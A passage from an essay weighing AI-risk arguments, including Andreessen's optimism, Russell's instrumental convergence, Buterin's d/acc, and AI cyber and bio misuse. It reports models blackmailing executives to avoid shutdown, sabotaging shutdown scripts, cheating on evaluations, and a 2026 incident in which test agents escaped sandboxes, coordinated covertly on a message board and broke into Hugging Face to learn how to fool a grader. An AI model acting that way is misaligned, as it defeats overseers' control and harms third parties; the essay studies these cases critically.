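The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the general argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), using the example of a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so a robot able to work this out has a reason to stop people from reaching the switch, even without a fear of death. Money, computing power and access to other systems would likewise help with almost any objective. Researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that systems with very different final aims have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

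Counting the possible outcomes shows why. Suppose that a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If its objective ranks the four outcomes at random, shutting down ranks first only a quarter of the time. With 99 other outcomes, it ranks first one time in a hundred. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, proves a general version of this for perfect optimisers with randomly drawn objectives. Developers neither draw objectives at random nor produce perfect optimisers, so the theorem gives no probability for any real system.

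Russell and his co-authors have also shown that some objectives avoid the problem. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a robot that is unsure what its user wants. Say there is an 80% chance that an action is worth 10 to the user and a 20% chance that it does 20 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot proposes the action and leaves the switch alone, the user allows the good action and stops the bad one, which is worth 8. In general, where *U* is the unknown value of the action,

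E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0),

so a robot with this objective never loses by leaving the decision to a user who judges correctly. The advantage disappears if the robot is certain about *U*, and it can reverse if the user makes mistakes.

Much therefore depends on a system's objective, which developers don't write directly into a modern model. They adjust billions of numbers until the model scores well in training. The score may reward something other than what they intended. In 2016, an AI system playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets for points without finishing the race. A model may also learn an aim that matches the intended one only during training. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end.

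This is the alignment problem, and Andreessen's essay doesn't discuss it. In Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, another venture capitalist objected to this omission, noting that Russell, Bostrom and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had all described the danger in detail. Still, the argument about coffee and the example of the boat that went in circles were weak evidence that AI would end humanity, and it was reasonable in 2023 to ask for more.

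### Blackmail, shutdown and cheating in tests

Researchers have since tested language models in situations where the argument predicts harmful behavior. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, gave 16 leading models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the shutdown and the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, the blackmail stopped.

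Lynch and colleagues acknowledge that their emails put the threat and the means of blackmail side by side and closed off gentler options, and they knew of no such blackmail in ordinary use. A model trained on many thrillers might have blackmailed because that was the only interesting way to continue the story. If so, it should have blackmailed most often when it treated the situation as fiction. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in under 7% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. What a model writes about its circumstances is weak evidence, but here it counts against the idea that the model was only continuing a story.

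The evidence on shutdown is more ambiguous. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, had models solve simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that switched the computer off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs, and still did so in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. But Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that the resistance vanished when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Much of the apparent self-preservation was probably an attempt to finish the task under conflicting instructions. That is less sinister, but it is still a problem if a model stops people from switching it off.

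Christopher Summerfield and colleagues made a broader complaint in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), comparing research on "scheming" models to the 1970s studies of apes that had supposedly learned language. Researchers in those studies relied on striking anecdotes, used few controls and read human motives into the apes' behaviour.

Cheating is easier to study because a model can cheat without plotting against people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of text by a set route. All five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined tried shortcuts, workarounds or forbidden actions, and GPT-5.4 cheated about 14% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety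 institute tried to cheat*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested models that companies had shared with it and found over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists the most interesting of these, together with 24 incidents from public documents, most of which METR believes occurred in real use. Because METR picked striking cases, the list shows the variety of such behaviour but not how common it is.

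For rates, the best current source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
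| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

These figures partly support the optimists. The model that cheated least is also one of the most capable on sale, and the cheating rates of two models from the same company differ by almost 55 percentage points, so capable models do not inevitably cheat often. Training can reduce cheating. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Bronson Schoen and colleagues taught o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception, and its rate of covert rule-breaking fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it was in a test, and this accounted for part of the improvement. A low rate in a test is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way elsewhere. Even a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would cheat in about 80 of every ten thousand runs.

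In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's alignment standards in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

### The Hugging Face incident

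The most serious case so far was a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. It ran many copies of the models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by issuing commands to a computer. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer that should have cut it off from the internet and from the other agents. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test the limits of what the models could do, as it explained when it disclosed the incident on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

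The test consisted of 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave one another messages through an internal service for installing software, which they also used to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that people had left exposed, and used these and previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They gained control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

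Three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so at most a few per cent took part. Most agents stayed out because they never came across the board. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack, over 90% joined in.

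The agents were trying to pass the test. OpenAI said in July that they were looking for the solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they expected the program to check how they had obtained them, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. The program made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

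Models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators could read it. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another stopped because its instructions did not cover Hugging Face, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but expected it to help the group. Some agents refused, including one that wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't."

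Much of this is what we would expect from Russell's argument. Some agents abandoned their own tasks and collected credentials and access because these might be useful to the group later. Nobody at OpenAI had chosen this behaviour. The company found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced the cheating. A day before it disclosed the attack, OpenAI had described another model slipping out of a sandbox. Zvi Mowshowitz discussed that case in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* and called such behaviour an early form of instrumental convergence.

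Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, because the results would help the others. This behavior fits the theory less well, and anyone who expects every AI system to protect itself above all has to explain it. A system that protects whatever serves its objective might give up its own run, but this version of the theory makes it harder to predict what a system will do.

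The incident was also a failure of ordinary management. A team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled the first security alert in July did not know what it meant. OpenAI later found that its usual instructions and software for customers could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. It also calculated that its existing monitoring system, if anyone had switched it on, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The outside researchers couldn't check this part of the account because OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. OpenAI could also redact what they wrote. The researchers took no payment and reported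 that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they marked.

OpenAI announced stronger controls in August. On 20 September, an agent that should have had no internet access found a route to a public chatbot and sent it questions. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for the second time in three months. By then it had acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions, some affecting government websites in the United States and Australia (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). When reporters uncovered another case, involving a wiki, OpenAI conceded that AI developers have no clear standard for disclosing such behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). The public record is therefore incomplete, and probably shows OpenAI's failures more fully than those of companies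 that disclose less.

OpenAI is not the only developer with such cases. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found a model trying to mine cryptocurrency without being told to, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that in April an Anthropic researcher learned that a model called Mythos had gained unauthorised access when it sent him an email.

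### What would prove either side wrong

In the a16z essay, Andreessen asks, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. These are fair questions. No one can falsify a prediction that AI will some day kill everyone, because the day can always lie further ahead. If the prediction came true, no one would be left to learn from it. Andreessen would have a point if that prediction were the safety researchers' whole case.

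But the researchers' case includes testable claims about existing systems. They say that models will break rules in pursuit of an objective, that they will do so even when they can state the rule, and that training will produce such behaviour without anyone intending it. All three claims could have turned out false by now, and none has. The researchers also expect the problem to persist as models improve. Their case would be much weaker if cheating and unauthorised actions fell close to zero in the most capable models and stayed there when the models could not tell a test from real work. Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra counts somewhat against the researchers, while the September escape, which came a month after OpenAI had tightened its controls, supports them.

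Andreessen's claim is also testable. If AI has no goals and remains under its owners' control, we would not expect hundreds of agents to attack a company against their developer's wishes. He could reply that the agents didn't want anything and only acted as training had shaped them to. That may well be true, but if his claim is compatible with the July 2026 attack, it is compatible with almost anything a machine might do and offers no reassurance.

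None of this evidence shows that AI will cause human extinction. The agents in July sought a passing score, and nothing in their reasoning suggests that they wanted to hurt people. Predicting a catastrophe from their behaviour requires assuming that later systems will keep the same faults while gaining far more power, and that people will fail to correct them in time. Each assumption is open to dispute. But the tests have refuted the claim that such behaviour is impossible in principle.

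The manifesto's claim that more technology can solve any material problem does badly by Andreessen's own standard of falsifiability. The claim sets no date, so no failure could count against it. If a problem remains unsolved, or technology has made it worse, as with lead in petrol, a defender can always say that more technology will solve it. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Technology and the Future of Humanity*, he makes the milder claim that technological progress is among humanity's most powerful tools for solving problems. History could have contradicted that, and on the whole it hasn't. But a powerful tool can also be dangerous, so the milder claim gives no reason to dismiss a risk.

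Later in the June essay, after comparing AI to a toaster, Andreessen calls it the likely "control layer for everything in the world" and says that how it is allowed to operate may matter more than anything else ever has. He is arguing against censorship there, and the two descriptions are in tension but don't strictly contradict each other, since a system could run everything without having aims. But if AI is going to run the world's power grids, banks and hospitals, a tendency to get round its instructions matters far more than a fault in a toaster, whether or not the AI is alive.

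### AI as a normal technology

Sceptics have a better argument than the category error. Patel also wrote a very popular account of the Hugging Face incident, in which he described three secret AI "civilizations" rising in succession. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, approvingly quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who called Patel's account "dangerously misleading". Seth accepted that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must greatly improve their testing and sandboxes, but he objected to the language. Saying that an agent "believed" something about the scoring program is a convenient way to describe the text the agent produced, but it can easily lead people to imagine a society of minds with plans for us.

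Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, goes further and argues that the agents had not been cheating or hacking. He says OpenAI had failed to restrict them, they followed a logical path to an outside server, and journalists repeated a story that flattered the company by making its product sound powerful. He is right that AI companies gain from such stories. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that this one was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants, where she used to audit systems, often physically disconnect critical computers from the internet. But the agents still broke in, even if the sandbox was insecure. They used stolen credentials, and some of them wrote that they shouldn't. The outside researchers also had over a thousand transcripts, so the story doesn't rest on OpenAI's word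 alone.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most complete sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform society, but over decades. After a method is invented, people have to build products with it and organisations have to change how they work, which is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. On loss of control, they doubt that anyone would give great power to a system that had not proved itself on less important work. They argue that a machine that misreads its instructions badly enough to cause a catastrophe would already have failed at minor tasks, and its owners would have noticed.

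Narayanan and Kapoor also think that safety researchers concentrate too much on giving a model the right aims. A bank limits what each cashier can do, keeps records and checks them, rather than relying on its cashiers' good character. They would treat AI the same way, with restricted permissions, monitoring, fail-safes and better cybersecurity. Their argument doesn't require AI to lack goals, so it is much easier to defend than Andreessen's. It is also less useful to him, because somebody has to make sure the restrictions and monitoring exist.

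The events of July support Narayanan and Kapoor in part. The missing precautions were ordinary ones, and Hugging Face's security team used its own AI tools to detect and stop the intrusion. However, the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It caused harm while OpenAI was still testing it, before any customer could find it unreliable and decide not to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would therefore have to start inside the laboratory, earlier than the gradual spread of a technology would normally require.

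### How likely do experts think extinction is?

Expert estimates differ by a factor of a thousand or more. LeCun has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01%. Hinton said in 2024 that it was 10% to 20% within thirty years. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate above 10% within the next decade, as Franzen (2026) notes in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, so his figure is mostly a forecast about systems that do not exist yet. Franzen worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

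Surveys give figures in between. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), asked 2,778 researchers how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues held in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. The two groups argued for months but hardly changed their estimates. The superforecasters have since turned out to be too cautious about AI's progress. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did that July. This is a reason to give their extinction figure less weight than their record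 would otherwise earn, though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

The disagreement matters in practice because the case for a delay depends heavily on the starting risk. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't use any of these numbers. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, but there is no comparable record of extinctions caused by a new technology, and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. They have a good case against relying on the exact figures. It applies to very low estimates as much as to high ones, and most of all to Andreessen's, because calling an event impossible by definition means giving it a probability of zero.

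## Misuse, existing law and defensive AI

An AI system doesn't need aims of its own to do harm if the person using it has bad ones. Andreessen accepts this. In his June 2023 a16z essay, he grants that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do harm. His remedy has three parts:

1. Nobody can suppress AI. Plutonium is rare, but AI is mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses. Stopping its spread would take a world government that watched every computer.
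2. The harmful acts are already crimes. Hacking the Pentagon, robbing a bank and making a bioweapon are illegal with or without AI. If someone finds a harmful use that is legal, legislators can ban that use.
3. Defenders can use the same tools. AI can help protect computers, guard against disease and find terrorists, and cryptographic signatures can show that a video is genuine.

He has no doubt that a world full of AI would be much safer than today's if the people now trying to ban AI worked on defence instead.

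### Keeping AI from attackers

ARTEX is a free program that directs AI models to search a network for weaknesses and break in. Security teams use such tools to test their own systems. ARTEX came out in July 2026, and attackers were abusing it within weeks. On 8 October it disappeared from GitHub, the site that had hosted the code, but it kept spreading. ThreatRoundup, in *FBI* (2026), cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, 90% of which first appeared after that date. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but the count supports Andreessen's view that published code is very hard to take back.

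The most capable models are easier to restrict because training one takes many specialised chips in large data centres, and governments can trace chips more easily than code. Developers can also refuse customers. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attackers running tools like ARTEX on cheap open models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers would not need illegal resellers if developers' restrictions had no effect, but the trade also shows that attackers can get around them. Andreessen is right that a ban on everyone's AI would take intolerable force, but he doesn't consider narrower rules for the few companies that train the largest models.

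### What prosecution can deter

Most harmful uses of AI were already crimes in 2023, though fake sexual images of real adults were an exception in much of the United States. Congress made publishing them a federal crime in May 2025. Andreessen recommends this procedure, but it took almost two years from the date of his essay.

Whether a law deters anyone depends on what an attacker expects to gain and lose. Say that an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, that a success brings in *B*, and that the police punish a share *a* of successful attackers, for whom the punishment is as bad as losing *F*. Attacking then pays when

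*q*(*B* − *aF*) > *c*.

An existing law can deter much less crime when AI makes attempts cheaper, even if the law itself doesn't change. Suppose one attempted cyberattack in a thousand succeeds and brings in $100,000. If each attempt takes $500 of a skilled person's time, the attacker loses money even with no police. If an AI agent does the same work for $5, and the punishment is equivalent to losing $1 million, the police would have to catch the culprit in at least 9.5% of successful attacks to make attacking unprofitable. Mieke Eoyang and colleagues at the think tank Third Way estimated in *To Catch a Hacker* (2018) that about 0.3% of reported cyber incidents in the United States led to an arrest.

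Prosecution hardly affects attackers who work for a foreign government. The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, linked about three quarters of them to states, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Since 2014, American prosecutors have charged Chinese and Russian officers with hacking, but their governments do not hand them over.

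Prosecution also comes after the harm, and a court cannot undo an epidemic the way it can order a thief to repay a bank. The maximum sentence for killing a million people is no worse than for killing one, and it does not deter an attacker who expects to die. This is why governments license explosives as well as punishing bombers. Andreessen does want to prevent such crimes, so his case depends mostly on defensive AI.

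### What tips the balance

A tool available to both attackers and defenders may help one side more. One reason is that attackers can try many targets. If each of 300 organisations has a 1% chance of having left a particular security hole open, an attacker who tries them all has a 95% chance of getting in somewhere (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Few people would spend weeks doing that, but AI agents can do it for little money.

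A software maker can repair a flaw once and send the repair to every user, so AI that finds flaws should help defenders in the long run. In the meantime, attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack users who haven't installed the repair. A company that needs 20 days to install repairs is safe if attackers need 30 days to build an attack, but it is exposed for 19 days if AI cuts that to one day.

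In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026), Martin describes a further reason given by David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC. An attacker's program gets a clear signal of whether it has succeeded, because it either gets in or doesn't, while a defender often has no such signal. An attacker also loses little from a failed attempt, whereas a defender works on live systems and may shut down a business with one bad change. Someone therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

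The FBI nevertheless wants organisations to contain AI attacks automatically while keeping human approval for payments, as Constantin (2026) reports in *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*. The two agencies disagree less than they seem to, because Chismon would judge automation partly by how far an action reaches and whether it can be reversed. A program can cut one laptop off from a network without waiting for a person, since that is easy to reverse, but it should not yet rewrite a hospital's firewall rules unsupervised.

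### The record of autumn 2026

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. At first the change was more visible in defence. The developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October. As of 3 November, officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months*).

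Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had reportedly used ARTEX to break into the European Commission. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns that had run since at least October against critical infrastructure around the world, including governments and police forces. The FBI named no culprits and announced no arrests (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). People still chose the targets and supervised the attacks, so this was misuse rather than loss of control.

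The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Andreessen could fairly cite this in favour of defence over new restrictions. But organisations have known about these practices for decades, many still haven't adopted them, and AI has made that neglect more dangerous. The finding may also partly reflect which attacks people notice. Martin reports that the current tools are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, and the NCSC warned that later ones might be stealthier. Neither the NCSC nor the FBI said how many incidents there had been, so the size of the rise is unknown.

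On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a practice network with no deliberately planted flaws. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours. Both measures are ordinary good practice, but few organisations have managed to install fixes that quickly.

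The evidence so far suggests that attackers have the advantage in the short run. Andreessen's prediction about the long run could still be right, since AI finds and repairs flaws faster than people did. But defenders benefit only if somebody installs the repairs.

### Why biology is different

Andreessen mentions bioweapons in the same breath as bank theft, but the balance between attack and defence is quite different:

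| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| A failed attempt | Costs almost nothing | Costs months of work and risks infection or arrest |
| A repair | A copy of new code, in hours or weeks | A new drug or vaccine, then a dose for each person |
| The damage | Mostly money and data, often recoverable | Deaths |
| Practice for defenders | Attacks every day | Very few attacks, and the first could be the worst |

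The first row favours defenders. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet as far as anyone knows its attempts to spread disease killed nobody. The rest of the table favours attackers. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacture took most of the year. AI can speed up the design, but design was already fast. Prosecution is also weak here. Anthrax sent through the American post killed five people in 2001, and the FBI's main suspect died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him.

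Evidence on how much AI helps such an attacker is mixed. In a 2024 study by the research organisation RAND, teams planned fictional attacks with or without a language model, and the model made no significant difference to the quality of their plans. In a 2025 test of practical virology knowledge by Jasper Götting and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. That year, both Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon.

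Answering questions is easier than working in a laboratory. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt standard virology tasks with either AI models or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers could not rule out a moderate benefit. The trial shows that practical skill was still a barrier for novices using models from mid-2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so the trial can't show how large that barrier is now.

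Defenders do have one advantage in biology because an attacker needs physical materials. Companies that make DNA to order can screen each order for known dangers. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in 2025 that AI could disguise harmful proteins from this screening software. They worked with its makers to fix it, but it still missed about 3% of the disguised versions most likely to work. This is the kind of defence Andreessen wants. But a company that screens its orders pays to protect people who aren't its customers, and may lose business to one that doesn't. Screening is therefore unlikely to become universal unless a rule requires it.

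### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin's reply to the manifesto, *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), starts from that gap between what is profitable and what is protective. He agrees that technology has done enormous good and that even a decade's delay does great harm, and he thinks American regulators are too slow to approve drugs. But he disagrees that a "techno-capital machine" will find the right path unaided. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed a treaty to protect it, and solar power became cheap after decades in which worried governments and companies paid for research. In his view, later technology often solves the problems of earlier technology, but only when people decide that it should, so the direction of progress matters as well as its speed.

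The direction he wants is towards defence, for political as well as safety reasons. Switzerland has been able to leave most power with its cantons and voters partly because its mountains make it hard to invade. On the open steppe, where attack was easy, people needed a strong ruler to protect them. Technology can change the terrain. If people are hard to attack, they have less need of a protector who may later oppress them. This is how Buterin connects the two halves of d/acc, defence and decentralisation. He divides the technologies he would speed up into four groups:

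- **Physical:** local energy and supplies, and communications that keep working in a war.
- **Biological:** air filters, cheap tests, monitoring of waste water for new diseases, and vaccines that many countries can make for themselves.
- **Cyber:** secure chips, hardened operating systems, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.
- **Information:** prediction markets and systems such as Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a social media post when users who usually disagree both find it helpful.

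### Superintelligence and the pause button

Buterin takes the risk from superintelligence far more seriously than Andreessen does. He thinks it could kill everyone, and that even a friendly superintelligence might leave people living like pets. But he distrusts giving one careful organisation control of it. In each of nine small polls of his social media followers, a majority preferred to delay advanced AI by ten years for everybody rather than let a single company, government or international body have it first. He also doubts that many competing AI systems would stay in balance. Ethereum needed years of deliberate effort to stop one piece of software from dominating its network, and an AI that improves itself could pull ahead much faster.

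His preferred path is to build AI as a tool that works closely with people, then tighten the connection through brain-computer interfaces, and perhaps eventually merge people with AI. This is the most speculative part of d/acc. It also depends on medical technology arriving before independent superintelligence, and he gives no strong reason to expect that.

Safety researchers objected that there might be only a few years left, too little time to build all these defences. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism of his essay and answered it in a follow-up, *d/acc* (2025). His first addition is legal liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue. Users would be mainly liable, since they decide what an AI does, but so would the companies that build or offer it, since users may be unable to pay. More unusually, he suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over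 and uses it to cause a catastrophe. That would give owners a reason to install security fixes, but it would also punish some victims of attacks. Like criminal punishment, liability has an upper limit, in this case the value of the company.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures each week from international bodies, at least one of them unconnected to any military. The signatures could only authorize all the chips together, so no government could quietly exempt its own army. Consumer devices would be unaffected, which makes the plan a good reply to Andreessen's claim that stopping AI means seizing everyone's computers, though rival governments would have to trust the bodies that sign. Buterin regards both measures as ways to gain time,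 because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

### Objections to d/acc

Accelerationists can object that nobody can separate defence from attack. ARTEX's search for weaknesses, for example, can serve attackers or defenders. Even a purely defensive technology can make attack more tempting. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, partly because a country that could block retaliation might be readier to strike first. Buterin accepts that some technologies are ambiguous, but says that ideas such as freedom are ambiguous too and still useful. The distinction does work for many products, such as air filters, which are hard to turn into weapons. It works worst for general AI models, which can help with almost anything, so d/acc supporters still need some other way to decide whether to release a more capable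 one.

People worried about extinction can object to Buterin's examples. Smog and the thinning ozone layer did visible damage for years before governments acted, and there was still time to repair it. If a superintelligence escaped control, there might be no second chance. Buterin's pause button is meant for this case, but someone would have to recognise the danger in time to use it.

Both kinds of critic might agree that market incentives alone will not steer development towards defence. An employer that installs air filters pays the full cost, while much of the benefit goes to people its workers would otherwise have infected. Buyers of software can't easily see how secure it is, so makers have more reason to compete on price and features. Some private money does go to defence. According to 80,000 Hours, the incubator Entrepreneur First launched a defensive technology programme inspired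 by Buterin's essay. But some of the most useful defences have no customers to support a start-up.

Buterin therefore wants new ways to pay for things that benefit everyone. One is quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations, so a hundred people giving $1 each raise $10,000, while one person giving $100 raises only $100. This rewards broad support without an official choosing the winners. He admits that it can favor well-known projects and leave nothing for the obscure software that everything else relies on. Governments can use the blunter method of ordering products in advance, as they did in 2020 with hundreds of millions of doses of Covid vaccine, before anyone knew which vaccines would work. Private companies did most of the development, but governments used public money to choose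 what those companies hurried to make.

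## The race with China

Buterin's plan to cut the world's computing power would work only if rival governments joined in. Many techno-optimists think China would not join, and that a country slowing down alone would give up its lead without making anybody safer. This argument links AI policy to defence policy more than any other, because it implies that any delay at home helps a military rival. Palantir uses the argument when it says that rivals will build AI weapons anyway, and politicians who want to override state AI laws often cite China too.

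In his a16z essay, Andreessen writes that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a tool of "authoritarian population control, full stop". He expects the party to export that system through its 5G networks, infrastructure loans and apps such as TikTok. He calls Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" and proposes the strategy he credits to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War. According to Fortune, he summarizes the aim as "We win, they lose", which echoes Reagan's words about the Soviet Union. A few weeks later he said that AI policy talks in Washington "go very differently" once China comes up, as Mollman reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’* (2023).

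Andreessen's conclusion depends on four premises: the two countries are in a race, the winner gains a lasting advantage, being cautious would mean losing the race, and Chinese dominance would be worse than the risks of haste. He argues mainly for the last, and his belief that AI cannot turn against people makes it much easier to accept. If he is wrong about that, haste could produce a system that nobody controls, and the United States would not win by building such a system first.

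Reagan is also an awkward model for a race without limits. He raised military spending sharply, but in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. Reagan liked to quote the Russian proverb "trust, but verify" about the treaty, which let each side inspect the other's bases.

### What counts as winning

People who speak of an AI race often mean different contests. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, implied a finish line when he said in December 2026 that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026). White House officials defined the race in 2025 as one for market share, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). Horowitz (2026), in *Why Open Source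 AI Will Determine America’s Future*, is most concerned about models that anyone can download. He argues that Chinese developers took the lead in these while the Biden administration favoured closed ones, and that the values built into Chinese models will shape the answers people get on billions of devices about Tiananmen Square or free speech.

Speed matters most if the race with China has a point after which the loser can't catch up. It matters less in a competition over customers or values, because a company that loses customers this year can win them back next year, and a government that dislikes the values in Chinese models can fund better free ones. Whether selling American chips to China is a success or a blunder also depends on what the two countries are competing for.

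### How far behind China is

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into a single index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

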